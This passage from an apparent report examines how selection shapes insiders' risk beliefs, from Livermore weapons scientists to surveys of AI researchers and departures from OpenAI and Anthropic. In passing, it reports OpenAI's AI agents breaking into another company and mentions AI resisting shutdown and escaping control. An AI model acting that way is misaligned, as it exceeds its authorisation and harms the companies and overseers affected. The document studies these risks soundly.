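Rotblat's account also has weaknesses as evidence. He wrote it forty years later, and he gathered his colleagues' reasons from conversations, not a survey. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances of his departure far more complicated than his "moralistic account", though "no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's own papers contradict parts of his story. It is also uncertain when he heard the news about Germany. He insisted to Sherwin that it was in October 1944, but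 Sherwin knew of no firm evidence before American investigators made a discovery that December.

### Who went to work at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson began as an opponent of nuclear weapons. In *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, a New York Times interview (Dreifus, 2002), he recalled debating a Livermore weapons designer at a high school and being surprised to like him. He moved to the town of Livermore in 1987 and published *Nuclear Rites*, a book about the laboratory's scientists, in 1996.

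Gusterson had no security clearance, so he could enter the laboratory's cafeteria but could not watch anyone work. He explains in *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?* that he began with one scientist, who talked for three hours and gave him the names of five colleagues, who then suggested others. He also shared houses with laboratory employees, went to local churches and joined the laboratory's baseball and basketball leagues. Yee (1998) notes in a review, also titled *Nuclear Rites*, that Gusterson's book of that name ends with comments from nine of the people he studied, including laboratory workers and activists.

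He had expected conservative Republicans, but more of the scientists he met were liberal than conservative. Some had protested against the Vietnam War or worked for civil rights. About 70% were active Christians, mostly in mainstream denominations.

When the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson asked weapons scientists at Livermore why they had taken the job, they mentioned the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork, and the advanced computers and lasers, but said little about politics. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, many also wanted more freedom than industry offered, without constantly having to seek grants as university scientists do. Donald King, an administrator who quit the laboratory and joined the antinuclear movement, said that most employees, himself included, had simply needed work and received a well-paid offer, according to a passage of *Nuclear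 Rites* reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group.

These answers suggest that recruits were not a self-selected group of Cold War enthusiasts, but they don't rule out selection for belief in deterrence. A person could oppose the Vietnam War and still think that nuclear weapons prevent larger wars. Suppose that out of 70 liberal and 30 conservative physics graduates, 35 of the liberals and 24 of the conservatives trust nuclear deterrence. If the laboratory hired only from those who trust it, about 59% of its staff would be liberal, even though every recruit believed in deterrence before arriving.

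At least one recruit remembered thinking this way. He had protested against the Vietnam War as a graduate student and then found few jobs for physicists. He decided that conventional weapons would actually kill people, while nuclear weapons would save lives by strengthening deterrence. He may have believed this before he needed a job, or needing one may have made the argument more convincing.

### How the laboratory taught confidence

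Gusterson thought that much of the scientists' confidence came from the laboratory itself, which "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements". He described how it did this through secrecy, apprenticeship and nuclear tests.

New scientists waited for investigators to approve their security clearance, and afterwards they could not discuss their work even at home. One wife learned what her husband was working on only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). Secrecy made the scientists feel part of an elite and more loyal to the group. It also led them to police themselves, for example by staying away from peace activists' meetings.

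Secrecy also made it harder to leave, since scientists could not show another employer all their work. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets* quotes Debra Rosenthal's interviews, published in 1990, with scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory in New Mexico. One said, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave." A scientist with no easy way out has a reason to believe that the work is right. A young designer at Los Alamos complained that secrecy also protected bad technical work, because no outsiders reviewed it.

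New designers learned from experienced ones until they had a test of their own. Gusterson told the antinuclear campaigner Caldicott in 2008 that they competed for places on the schedule, which had room for about 18 tests a year in the late 1980s. A leading designer might prepare for 18 months and work 80-hour weeks near the end. The team then watched the needles on its instruments flicker as the bomb exploded underground. If the explosion was as strong as they had predicted, they knew they had understood the physics.

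Gusterson believed that these successes also convinced the scientists, at a deep level, that they controlled the weapons and not the other way around. He thought a test came to stand for deterrence as a whole, so that seeing a skilled team make a bomb behave as predicted made it easier for the scientists to believe that skilled governments could keep such bombs from ever being used.

But a successful test is evidence only about the bomb, not about what a frightened government would do in a crisis. The designers were experts on bombs but often not on how governments behave. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Gusterson found that most people at the weapons laboratories did not know that the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed the United States to negotiate nuclear disarmament. When one warhead designer told him flatly that he was wrong, Gusterson mailed him a copy of the treaty.

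When Gusterson asked the scientists whether they had nightmares about nuclear war and whether the weapons would ever be used, they answered "No, of course not" to both questions. Most considered Western countries stable and rational enough to own nuclear weapons, but not countries such as Iran or North Korea. A few evangelical designers, however, believed their work was part of God's plan to end the world in fire, which suggests that they expected the weapons to be used.

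History gave the majority some reason for confidence, but not for certainty. By 1987, nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for 42 years. By the method used earlier for Challenger's 24 safe flights, that record is compatible with an annual chance of nuclear attack as high as about 7%. Even a 1% annual chance, which would allow 42 years without an attack 66% of the time, would mean a 33% chance of at least one during a designer's 40-year career.

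The scientists' calm may also have hidden some doubts. They repeatedly told Gusterson that they thought about the ethics of their work but that their colleagues did not. They could not all have been right about their colleagues. The laboratory gave them no place to discuss the subject, so each could mistake the others' silence for a lack of concern. Rosenthal likewise reported that scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia never talked about the ethics of their work.

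### How activists learned to be afraid

Gusterson also studied the laboratory's opponents and found that they, too, learned how to feel about the bomb. While weapons scientists spoke of "collateral damage" and learned to think about explosions as technical events, the antinuclear movement taught people to imagine what an explosion would do to their own bodies. Doctors were especially effective because they could describe the injuries in detail and with authority. In MIT Technology Review's summary, activists more or less had to embrace the sense of vulnerability that the scientists had to repress.

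The magazine's reviewer, who had interviewed activists for another book, thought Gusterson gave too much weight to personal fear. Those activists said they were driven less by the thought of their own deaths than by the threat to the world they would leave behind. Even if the reviewer is right about what activists feared, they could have learned that concern from one another.

The reviewer believed that the scientists were wrong and "blinded by their investment in their work", and criticized Gusterson for not judging who was right. But a belief learned at work is not necessarily false, since designers learned correct physics from their mentors too. Someone would have to examine the designers' reasons for trusting deterrence to decide whether they were too confident about nuclear war.

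### Recruits, veterans and a visitor

Gusterson's account suggests that recruits arrived less calm than the veterans and grew calmer at work, but he did not measure anyone's beliefs before they joined. He asked people to remember why they had made a decision, sometimes decades later. MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed* (2002) reports his warning that memory is too complex and fragmented to treat such interviews as objective.

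His way of finding people could also have made the scientists look more alike than they were. Someone who agrees to talk is likely to recommend colleagues who are friendly and comfortable with the work. Physicists who turned down a job at Livermore were outside this network, and he describes few who left. He also concentrated on one laboratory, though he later did fieldwork at Los Alamos, which he found somewhat more Republican. Rosenthal's interviews suggest that the silence about ethics was not limited to Livermore.

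Three older scientists who had seen bombs explode above ground reacted differently. One called what he saw "very spectacular". Another felt a heaviness that left him with lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, and eventually stopped working on weapons. His fear came before he left, as the attrition explanation predicts. King's case is harder to classify, because his brief account doesn't show whether he turned against the work before or after he quit.

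Veterans were less confident than newcomers about some things. When the United States was negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in the 1990s, older scientists at Livermore thought they had to explode bombs to be sure the weapons worked, while younger ones had more faith in simulations. The veterans may have understood the limits of simulation better, or they may have been defending the kind of work they knew.

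The clearest change Gusterson reports is in himself. He arrived afraid of nuclear war and had bad dreams about it, but the dreams stopped after he had spent years among the scientists. His reason for joining them was not that he thought the weapons were safe, and his career did not depend on defending the weapons, so neither self-selection by belief nor the scientists' financial interests can explain the change. But the Cold War ended during the same period, which probably made many people less afraid. He also remained unconvinced by the scientists' main argument, and he ended a later talk by showing a picture of a nuclear missile and asking the audience whether they shared the scientists' faith that it would always stay in its silo.

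## What surveys of AI researchers show about who is asked

Gusterson found his interviewees through one another's recommendations, so it was hard to tell how typical they were. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have answered much larger surveys, and many have given numerical estimates of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The insiders in this section are AI researchers at companies, universities or safety organizations. Their typical estimate depends heavily on which of them answer and exactly what they are asked.

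Selection can distort a survey at three points. People choose their field partly because of what they believe, the survey's organizers choose whom to invite, and some of those invited don't reply. A poll of a climbing club, for example, would miss people too frightened to climb, climbers who belong to no club, and members who didn't reply.

### A median of 5% in 2023

The most widely cited figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. They had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

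| Probability that this outcome results from | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for losing control of AI, even though losing control is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction and so should have received a lower figure. The difference in opinion was probably small. The share who gave at least 10% was 47% for AI advances in general and 51% for losing control, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, that was enough to double the median.

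The mean answer to the question about AI advances in general was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). This is more than three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. In its *FAQ* on the survey, AI Impacts doubts that the 5% median comes from respondents clumsily expressing a tiny risk, because someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%.

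AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, so the 2023 figures are still a common benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 241 AI models with those of the same 1,321 researchers.

News reports sometimes use even older figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that studies how to keep AI under control, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Fortune (2026) said his estimate was close to the 10% median for one question in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. But only 162 people answered that question, which covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction and had no time limit.

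### The people who did not answer

Everyone in the 2023 survey also had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to say how good or bad the result would be. Of those who answered, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Among everyone invited, the share could range from 9%, if none of the 85% who didn't respond would have given that answer, to 94%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the share would be below half if fewer than about 49% of the people who didn't respond held this view.

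Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This could have been a serious problem, since company researchers are the insiders most likely to benefit from thinking AI is safe. However, industry and academic respondents both had a median of 5%, so giving industry more weight would barely change the result. The comparison can't show whether the company researchers who answered think like those who did not.

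Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined to take the survey after reading the questions because many seemed to take an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, and called the questions about extinction baseless speculation. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers.

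Refusals like Dietterich's would make the survey too pessimistic, but not very many people can have refused after seeing the questions. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people had to open the survey to learn what it asked, and 492 opened it without answering anything. Even if all 492 had answered and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share of respondents putting it at 5% or more would have fallen only from 58% to 49%. Some people may also have recognized the organizers and never opened the survey.

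Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out conferences devoted to AI ethics. A higher response rate would not fix this, because AI Impacts never invited researchers who publish only at those conferences.

People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts accepts that this is probably true of people who work on existential risk, but thinks they were too few to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave estimates above the median, removing them would only move the median to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which was still 5%. Respondents who had thought about the subject only a little, or very little, also had a median of 5%. The 5% median therefore seems to describe the views of conference authors in 2023 fairly, though it may be a poor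 forecast.

### What worries researchers most

AI researchers appear much less concerned about extinction when they are asked a different question. A team at University College London surveyed researchers in the summer of 2024, according to *Visions, values, voices* (2025). More than 4,000 took part, and O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) believe it is the largest survey of its kind, as they write in *What are AI researchers worried about?* The survey included the open question "What worries you most about AI?"

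Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, while 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% misuse and 8.8% misinformation. The share mentioning existential risk was similar in academia and industry.

These answers are compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because someone can think a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and still worry most about a more immediate problem. AI Impacts' respondents also seem to have thought this way. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven possible problems deserved, false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

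The low figure also depends on how Karanam divided the answers. Another 4.0% named the control of AI or its alignment with human values, 2.0% named advanced AI, and 1.0% named human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most about 10% of answers, roughly the same share as malicious use. But some of those respondents may not have had extinction in mind.

AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, says the London team's survey had a response rate of 4%. It also criticizes the team for not being transparent about whom it invited and for apparently excluding 20% of completed surveys. With a response rate this low, the results could differ more from the views of everyone invited, in either direction, than they would if more people had responded.

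Industry researchers did differ from academics on a question closer to their employers' interests. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of industry researchers thought companies should be allowed to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were closer to the public, and were even more likely than the public to say that companies should need the creator's explicit permission.

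### People who study a risk because they fear it

Selection can also raise a group's estimates of the danger. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a stronger reason to make a career of preventing it than someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. People who work on AI safety would then give high estimates even if nothing they learned at work had changed their minds.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of the 1,090 emailed. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry researchers 3.57. But the survey included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program in Cambridge.

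Field also found that people who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. One concept the survey covered was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. The better people knew this concept, the less they tended to agree that the risks are overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Sjöberg found a similarly weak link among the public, but in the opposite direction.

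Field suggests that some skeptics haven't encountered the arguments. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, and the few safety researchers, who were both worried and well informed, could have produced much of the correlation. The survey included a small test of cause and effect, in which participants read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about dangerous technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were not statistically significant, though a short excerpt is a weak substitute for months of study.

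Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern. The median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. They noted that people may have thought about it because they were concerned. On the separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the two groups had the same median.

Kestin and Soares found high estimates of the danger among people who chose to attend a talk about it. Soares, who leads an organization that warns about advanced AI, gave the talk at Harvard in March 2026, based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. They answered nearly the same question as the 1,321 AI researchers, but assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Their median answer before the talk was 40 to 60%.

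Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to those of people who knew little, so prior study doesn't seem to explain the high figures. After the talk, nine of the 15 people who had known only a little raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

In February 2026, the organizers of a meeting for leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work surveyed the people who planned to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they already shared certain ideas. The respondents had therefore been selected twice, first by career and then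 by invitation.

### Specialists and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared specialists with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. According to Grace and colleagues, the 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI specialists and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk. These figures are in the table with the others.

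| Who answered | Date | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Existential-risk specialists | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI conference authors | October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% |
| Existential-risk and AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
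| Audience at a talk on AI risk | March 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, if companies are largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

Differences in who answered can't explain the whole range of estimates, because the dates and questions also differed. But the tournament's participants estimated the same outcome in the same year, and the existential-risk specialists' median estimate was still 12.5 times the superforecasters'.

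Selection alone could produce a gap of this size. In the hypothetical pool of 1,000 people at the start of this report, the median estimate was 1%. If only the more worried half went into safety work, their median would be about 4.7%, and if only the most worried quarter did, it would be about 14%, or 14 times that of the whole pool. This doesn't show that selection caused the tournament's gap, because the spread of opinion in the example is invented.

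Superforecasters might also have given low estimates because they expected slower progress in AI. That would fit poorly with more recent forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. But in 2022, superforecasters may have been more skeptical about AI progress.

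### Whose interests favor which estimate

In an online discussion of the tournament, one reader suggested that only people who put the risk above 1% would bother to become AI safety researchers. Another replied that forecasters with estimates that high might already have left general forecasting to work on AI safety, which would lower the average among those who remained. If both are right, both groups are self-selected, and neither is a neutral baseline.

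The readers also disagreed about motives. One argued that safety researchers' jobs and status depend on the risk being high. Others answered that safety research is a poor way to become rich or famous, and that many who do it could easily find other work. AI developers have an obvious reason to play down the danger, since doing so would help their profits and reputation. One reader objected that arguments from motive are too easy to make, because they would apply equally well to people who study nuclear war or climate change.

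Developers usually have more money at stake, but that doesn't necessarily make them more biased. In the experiments on valuing a company, agents paid a fixed fee still favored the client they had to answer to. Colleagues and donors who expect warnings could bias a safety researcher on a modest salary in the same way. Motives are a reason to look for bias on both sides, but they can't show how large the bias is or which estimate is closer to the truth.

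### Company researchers who expect powerful AI

People may also join an AI company because they believe the technology will be extremely powerful. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at companies building the most advanced AI models, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Ten of the 25 came through personal connections or other participants' recommendations, so the sample has some of the same weaknesses as Gusterson's.

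The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI that could automate AI research, while the academics more often expected major obstacles. Some participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. Company researchers said that they often discussed the possibility that AI would rapidly improve itself, and that their leaders encouraged this. An academic said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". At Livermore, by contrast, insiders rarely discussed the larger dangers of their work.

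This difference has possible explanations besides selection. One participant said that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen skeptics' predictions fail, which would give insiders better evidence. More skeptical participants noted that the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what AI can do. Such exaggeration could also make AI sound more dangerous, whereas hazardous industries usually offer reassurance about their risks.

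Someone who expects powerful AI to exist can be optimistic about controlling it and still give a high estimate of the overall danger. Suppose university researchers think there is a 40% chance that powerful AI will exist by some date, and a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. Their overall estimate is 4%. Company researchers think the chances are 90% and 5%, for an overall estimate of 4.5%. In a survey about the overall danger, the company researchers would look slightly more worried. If everyone had to assume that powerful AI will exist, the company researchers would look half as worried as the university researchers.

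The London survey partly supports this distinction. Tech Brew reports that researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks. But in AI Impacts' survey, industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability of extremely bad outcomes, even when they were asked to assume that highly capable AI would exist. The industry group included many kinds of companies, so this result may not apply to the few building the most advanced models.

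### Estimates from before people joined

None of these surveys can show whether working at an AI company changes people's estimates, because none recorded the same people's views before and after they joined. The closest evidence is Grace and colleagues' data on experience. The share who gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes was 54% among people with at least five years in their field, 51% among those with at least ten, and 48% among those with at least twenty. The share may be lower among more experienced researchers because they became less worried over time, because worried colleagues left, or because people who entered the field earlier were less worried from the start.

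A better study would ask doctoral students for their estimates before they look for jobs and ask them again a few years later. Suppose the students who later join companies start with a median of 4%, and those who stay at universities start with 6%. Three years later the medians are 3% and 7%. Half of the final gap of four percentage points existed before anyone took a job, and the other half developed afterwards. A survey taken only at the end would show the whole gap but not how much of it existed before the students took jobs.

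The later change could still come from better information inside the companies or from motivated reasoning. Researchers could learn more by including people who turned down offers from the same companies, and by recording what evidence each group had seen. They would also have to keep the most worried participants from dropping out of the study.

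## Who refuses, leaves or stays at AI companies

No survey has tracked AI researchers as they took jobs, but some recruitment and departures at AI companies are on the public record. This section covers employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, mainly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic. Unlike a chemical worker, who escapes the plant's fumes by quitting, a researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone is no safer after resigning. The decision to join or leave therefore depends less on personal danger than on whether researchers think their own work makes a catastrophe more likely.

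### Who refuses to join

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company. According to Gao, employees who care a lot about the danger often leave, largely because they become very stressed. Both patterns would make the company's staff less worried on average. But this is one employee's impression, and Gao gave no numbers.

Gao also thought that many colleagues have no strong opinion about where AI is heading. They see their work as a job and think more about their pay, coworkers and families. If so, some of the calm inside OpenAI comes from people who have never tried to estimate the danger, and neither selection on belief nor motivated reasoning is needed to explain that part.

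Some people who worry about AI advise others not to apply. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, a post addressed to the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues that safety work at OpenAI takes unusual skill, because a person has to get along with the company's leaders without losing their own moral and strategic judgment. It concludes that OpenAI should have to show that joining is worthwhile. Others reply that if OpenAI has become less careful, it needs more cautious employees. The advice could be good for each person who follows it and still leave the company less cautious. Each refusal also means that the next worried applicant would have fewer like-minded colleagues there, much like the cycle that Schneider described.

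Reputation may have a similar effect. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has talked at length off the record with researchers at the leading companies, told Qureshi in June 2026 that "doomer" had become a low-status label in Silicon Valley. Sun thought this steered impressionable young people away from careful work and toward building more powerful systems, though technical safety research seemed less affected.

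Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company has presented itself as the one most concerned with safety, so it can recruit people who would turn OpenAI down. Its reputation may attract people with middling estimates of the danger, who are more worried than most engineers, but it is unlikely to attract the most worried. Nate Soares, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, describes experts as divided between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilization and those who see a chance above 90%. People in the first group might think a careful company could prevent the disaster, but those in the second have little reason to think so, because at those odds even a careful company would probably fail.

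Rapid hiring can change a company's average opinion faster than departures can. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), Anthropic grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. At least 82% of its staff had therefore joined in the previous 21 months. Suppose 80% of the original 940 were seriously worried about extinction, but only 40% of the newcomers were. If nobody left or changed their mind, the worried share would fall from 80% to 47%. If one in eight of the worried original employees then resigned, it would fall only one more point, to 46%.

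### Departures from 2020 to 2026

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with several colleagues to start a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has since said they wanted to pursue their own ideas about building AI safely instead of continuing to argue with OpenAI's leaders.

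Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left in May 2024. The company had created the team a year earlier to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. One leader, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The other, Ilya Sutskever, said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. OpenAI then broke up the team and gave its work to other groups.

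Daniel Kokotajlo gave a rare headcount in August 2024, estimating that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI and that only about 16 remained. He had resigned that spring because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and he didn't know everyone's reasons for leaving. It is hard to tell how unusual the losses were without turnover figures for OpenAI's other teams.

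Even if all 14 had left out of worry, the worried share of OpenAI's staff would have fallen by at most about 1.4 percentage points, because the company had more than 1,000 employees by then. But OpenAI would have lost nearly half the people whose job was to study the danger. Attrition can therefore weaken a company's judgment of a risk without much changing the results of a staff survey.

More people left in February 2026. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned, partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", and that an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns. OpenAI also dissolved its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone, but the team's former head, Joshua Achiam, still worked at OpenAI in July. Axios added that most people at these companies remained confident they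 could steer the technology, though it cited no survey.

In early September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first".

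In October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that the company had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at another company. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

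OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals could affect what other employees say. In an open letter quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three fired researchers wrote that statements about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". If that is true, OpenAI's staff could sound calmer without being less worried.

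Many people who left OpenAI stayed in the industry. Leike, for example, moved to Anthropic. Suppose that one company has 1,000 employees, 300 of them worried, and another has 500, 250 of them worried. If 100 worried people move from the first to the second, the worried share falls from 30% to 22% at the first company and rises from 50% to 58% at the second, but stays at 37% across both. Surveying only one of the companies would give the false impression that opinion in the industry had shifted.

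### Agreements that discouraged leavers from speaking

For years, OpenAI's exit agreements could have kept former employees from sharing their opinions of the company publicly. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

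Such a penalty affects both how many former employees speak publicly and which ones do. Suppose twelve people resign over safety, ten of them moderately worried and two convinced that disaster is close. If speaking would cost each of them $1 million, perhaps only the last two would do it. Outsiders would think that few people had left over safety and that those few were extreme. Rotblat's enforced silence about leaving Los Alamos similarly left the public record incomplete.

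Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Within days the company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also barred criticism, and said it would not enforce those terms against people who raised safety concerns.

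In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It lists human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI. The Hill reports that six of the 13 stayed anonymous. The group complained that broad confidentiality agreements still let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem, and asked the companies not to forbid criticism about risk.

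Ending the ban on criticism did not settle what employees may reveal. The 2026 dispute at OpenAI was about sensitive information. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A former employee may now be free to call a company reckless but not to describe the evidence, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell a well-informed warning from a general fear.

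### Worried people who stayed

Two days after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about what AI developers believe. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, well above what most people would expect from someone in his job. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he thought the risk from present models was low but worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arising from AI systems that improve themselves. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for controlling such a system.

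Coxon and Hubinger seem to have agreed about the danger but disagreed about the company. An outsider who assumed that people who leave are worried and those who stay are calm would have misjudged Hubinger.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". At NASA, more senior employees were less concerned. Marks gave no figures. Rapid hiring could produce such a pattern, because senior people often joined when the field was smaller and a larger share of its recruits were worried about AI. They may also know more, or feel freer to say what they think.

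People worried about AI risk sometimes return to the companies they left. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment methods, and that most people could then die.

The broadest evidence of worry among insiders is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of AI companies published on July 28, 2026. They warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Akrolsmir (2026) recorded 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, and the total later reached 1,324, according to Willison. Amodei, Coxon, Hubinger,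 Gao, Wang and OpenAI's chief scientist all signed.

Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. Mowshowitz reproduces the figures:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
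| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough, partly because LinkedIn lists people who have left a company or who exaggerate their connection to it. The figure of 10,219 also appears to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signers included people from other parts of Google, so the true share at DeepMind was probably lower.

Anthropic's staff signed the statement at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. This difference is consistent with worried people avoiding OpenAI or leaving it for Anthropic. But Anthropic's chief executive had signed, which may have made signing feel safer or even expected there, and the organizers may have had more contacts at the company. Both companies endorsed the statement, so employees who signed were not defying their employer.

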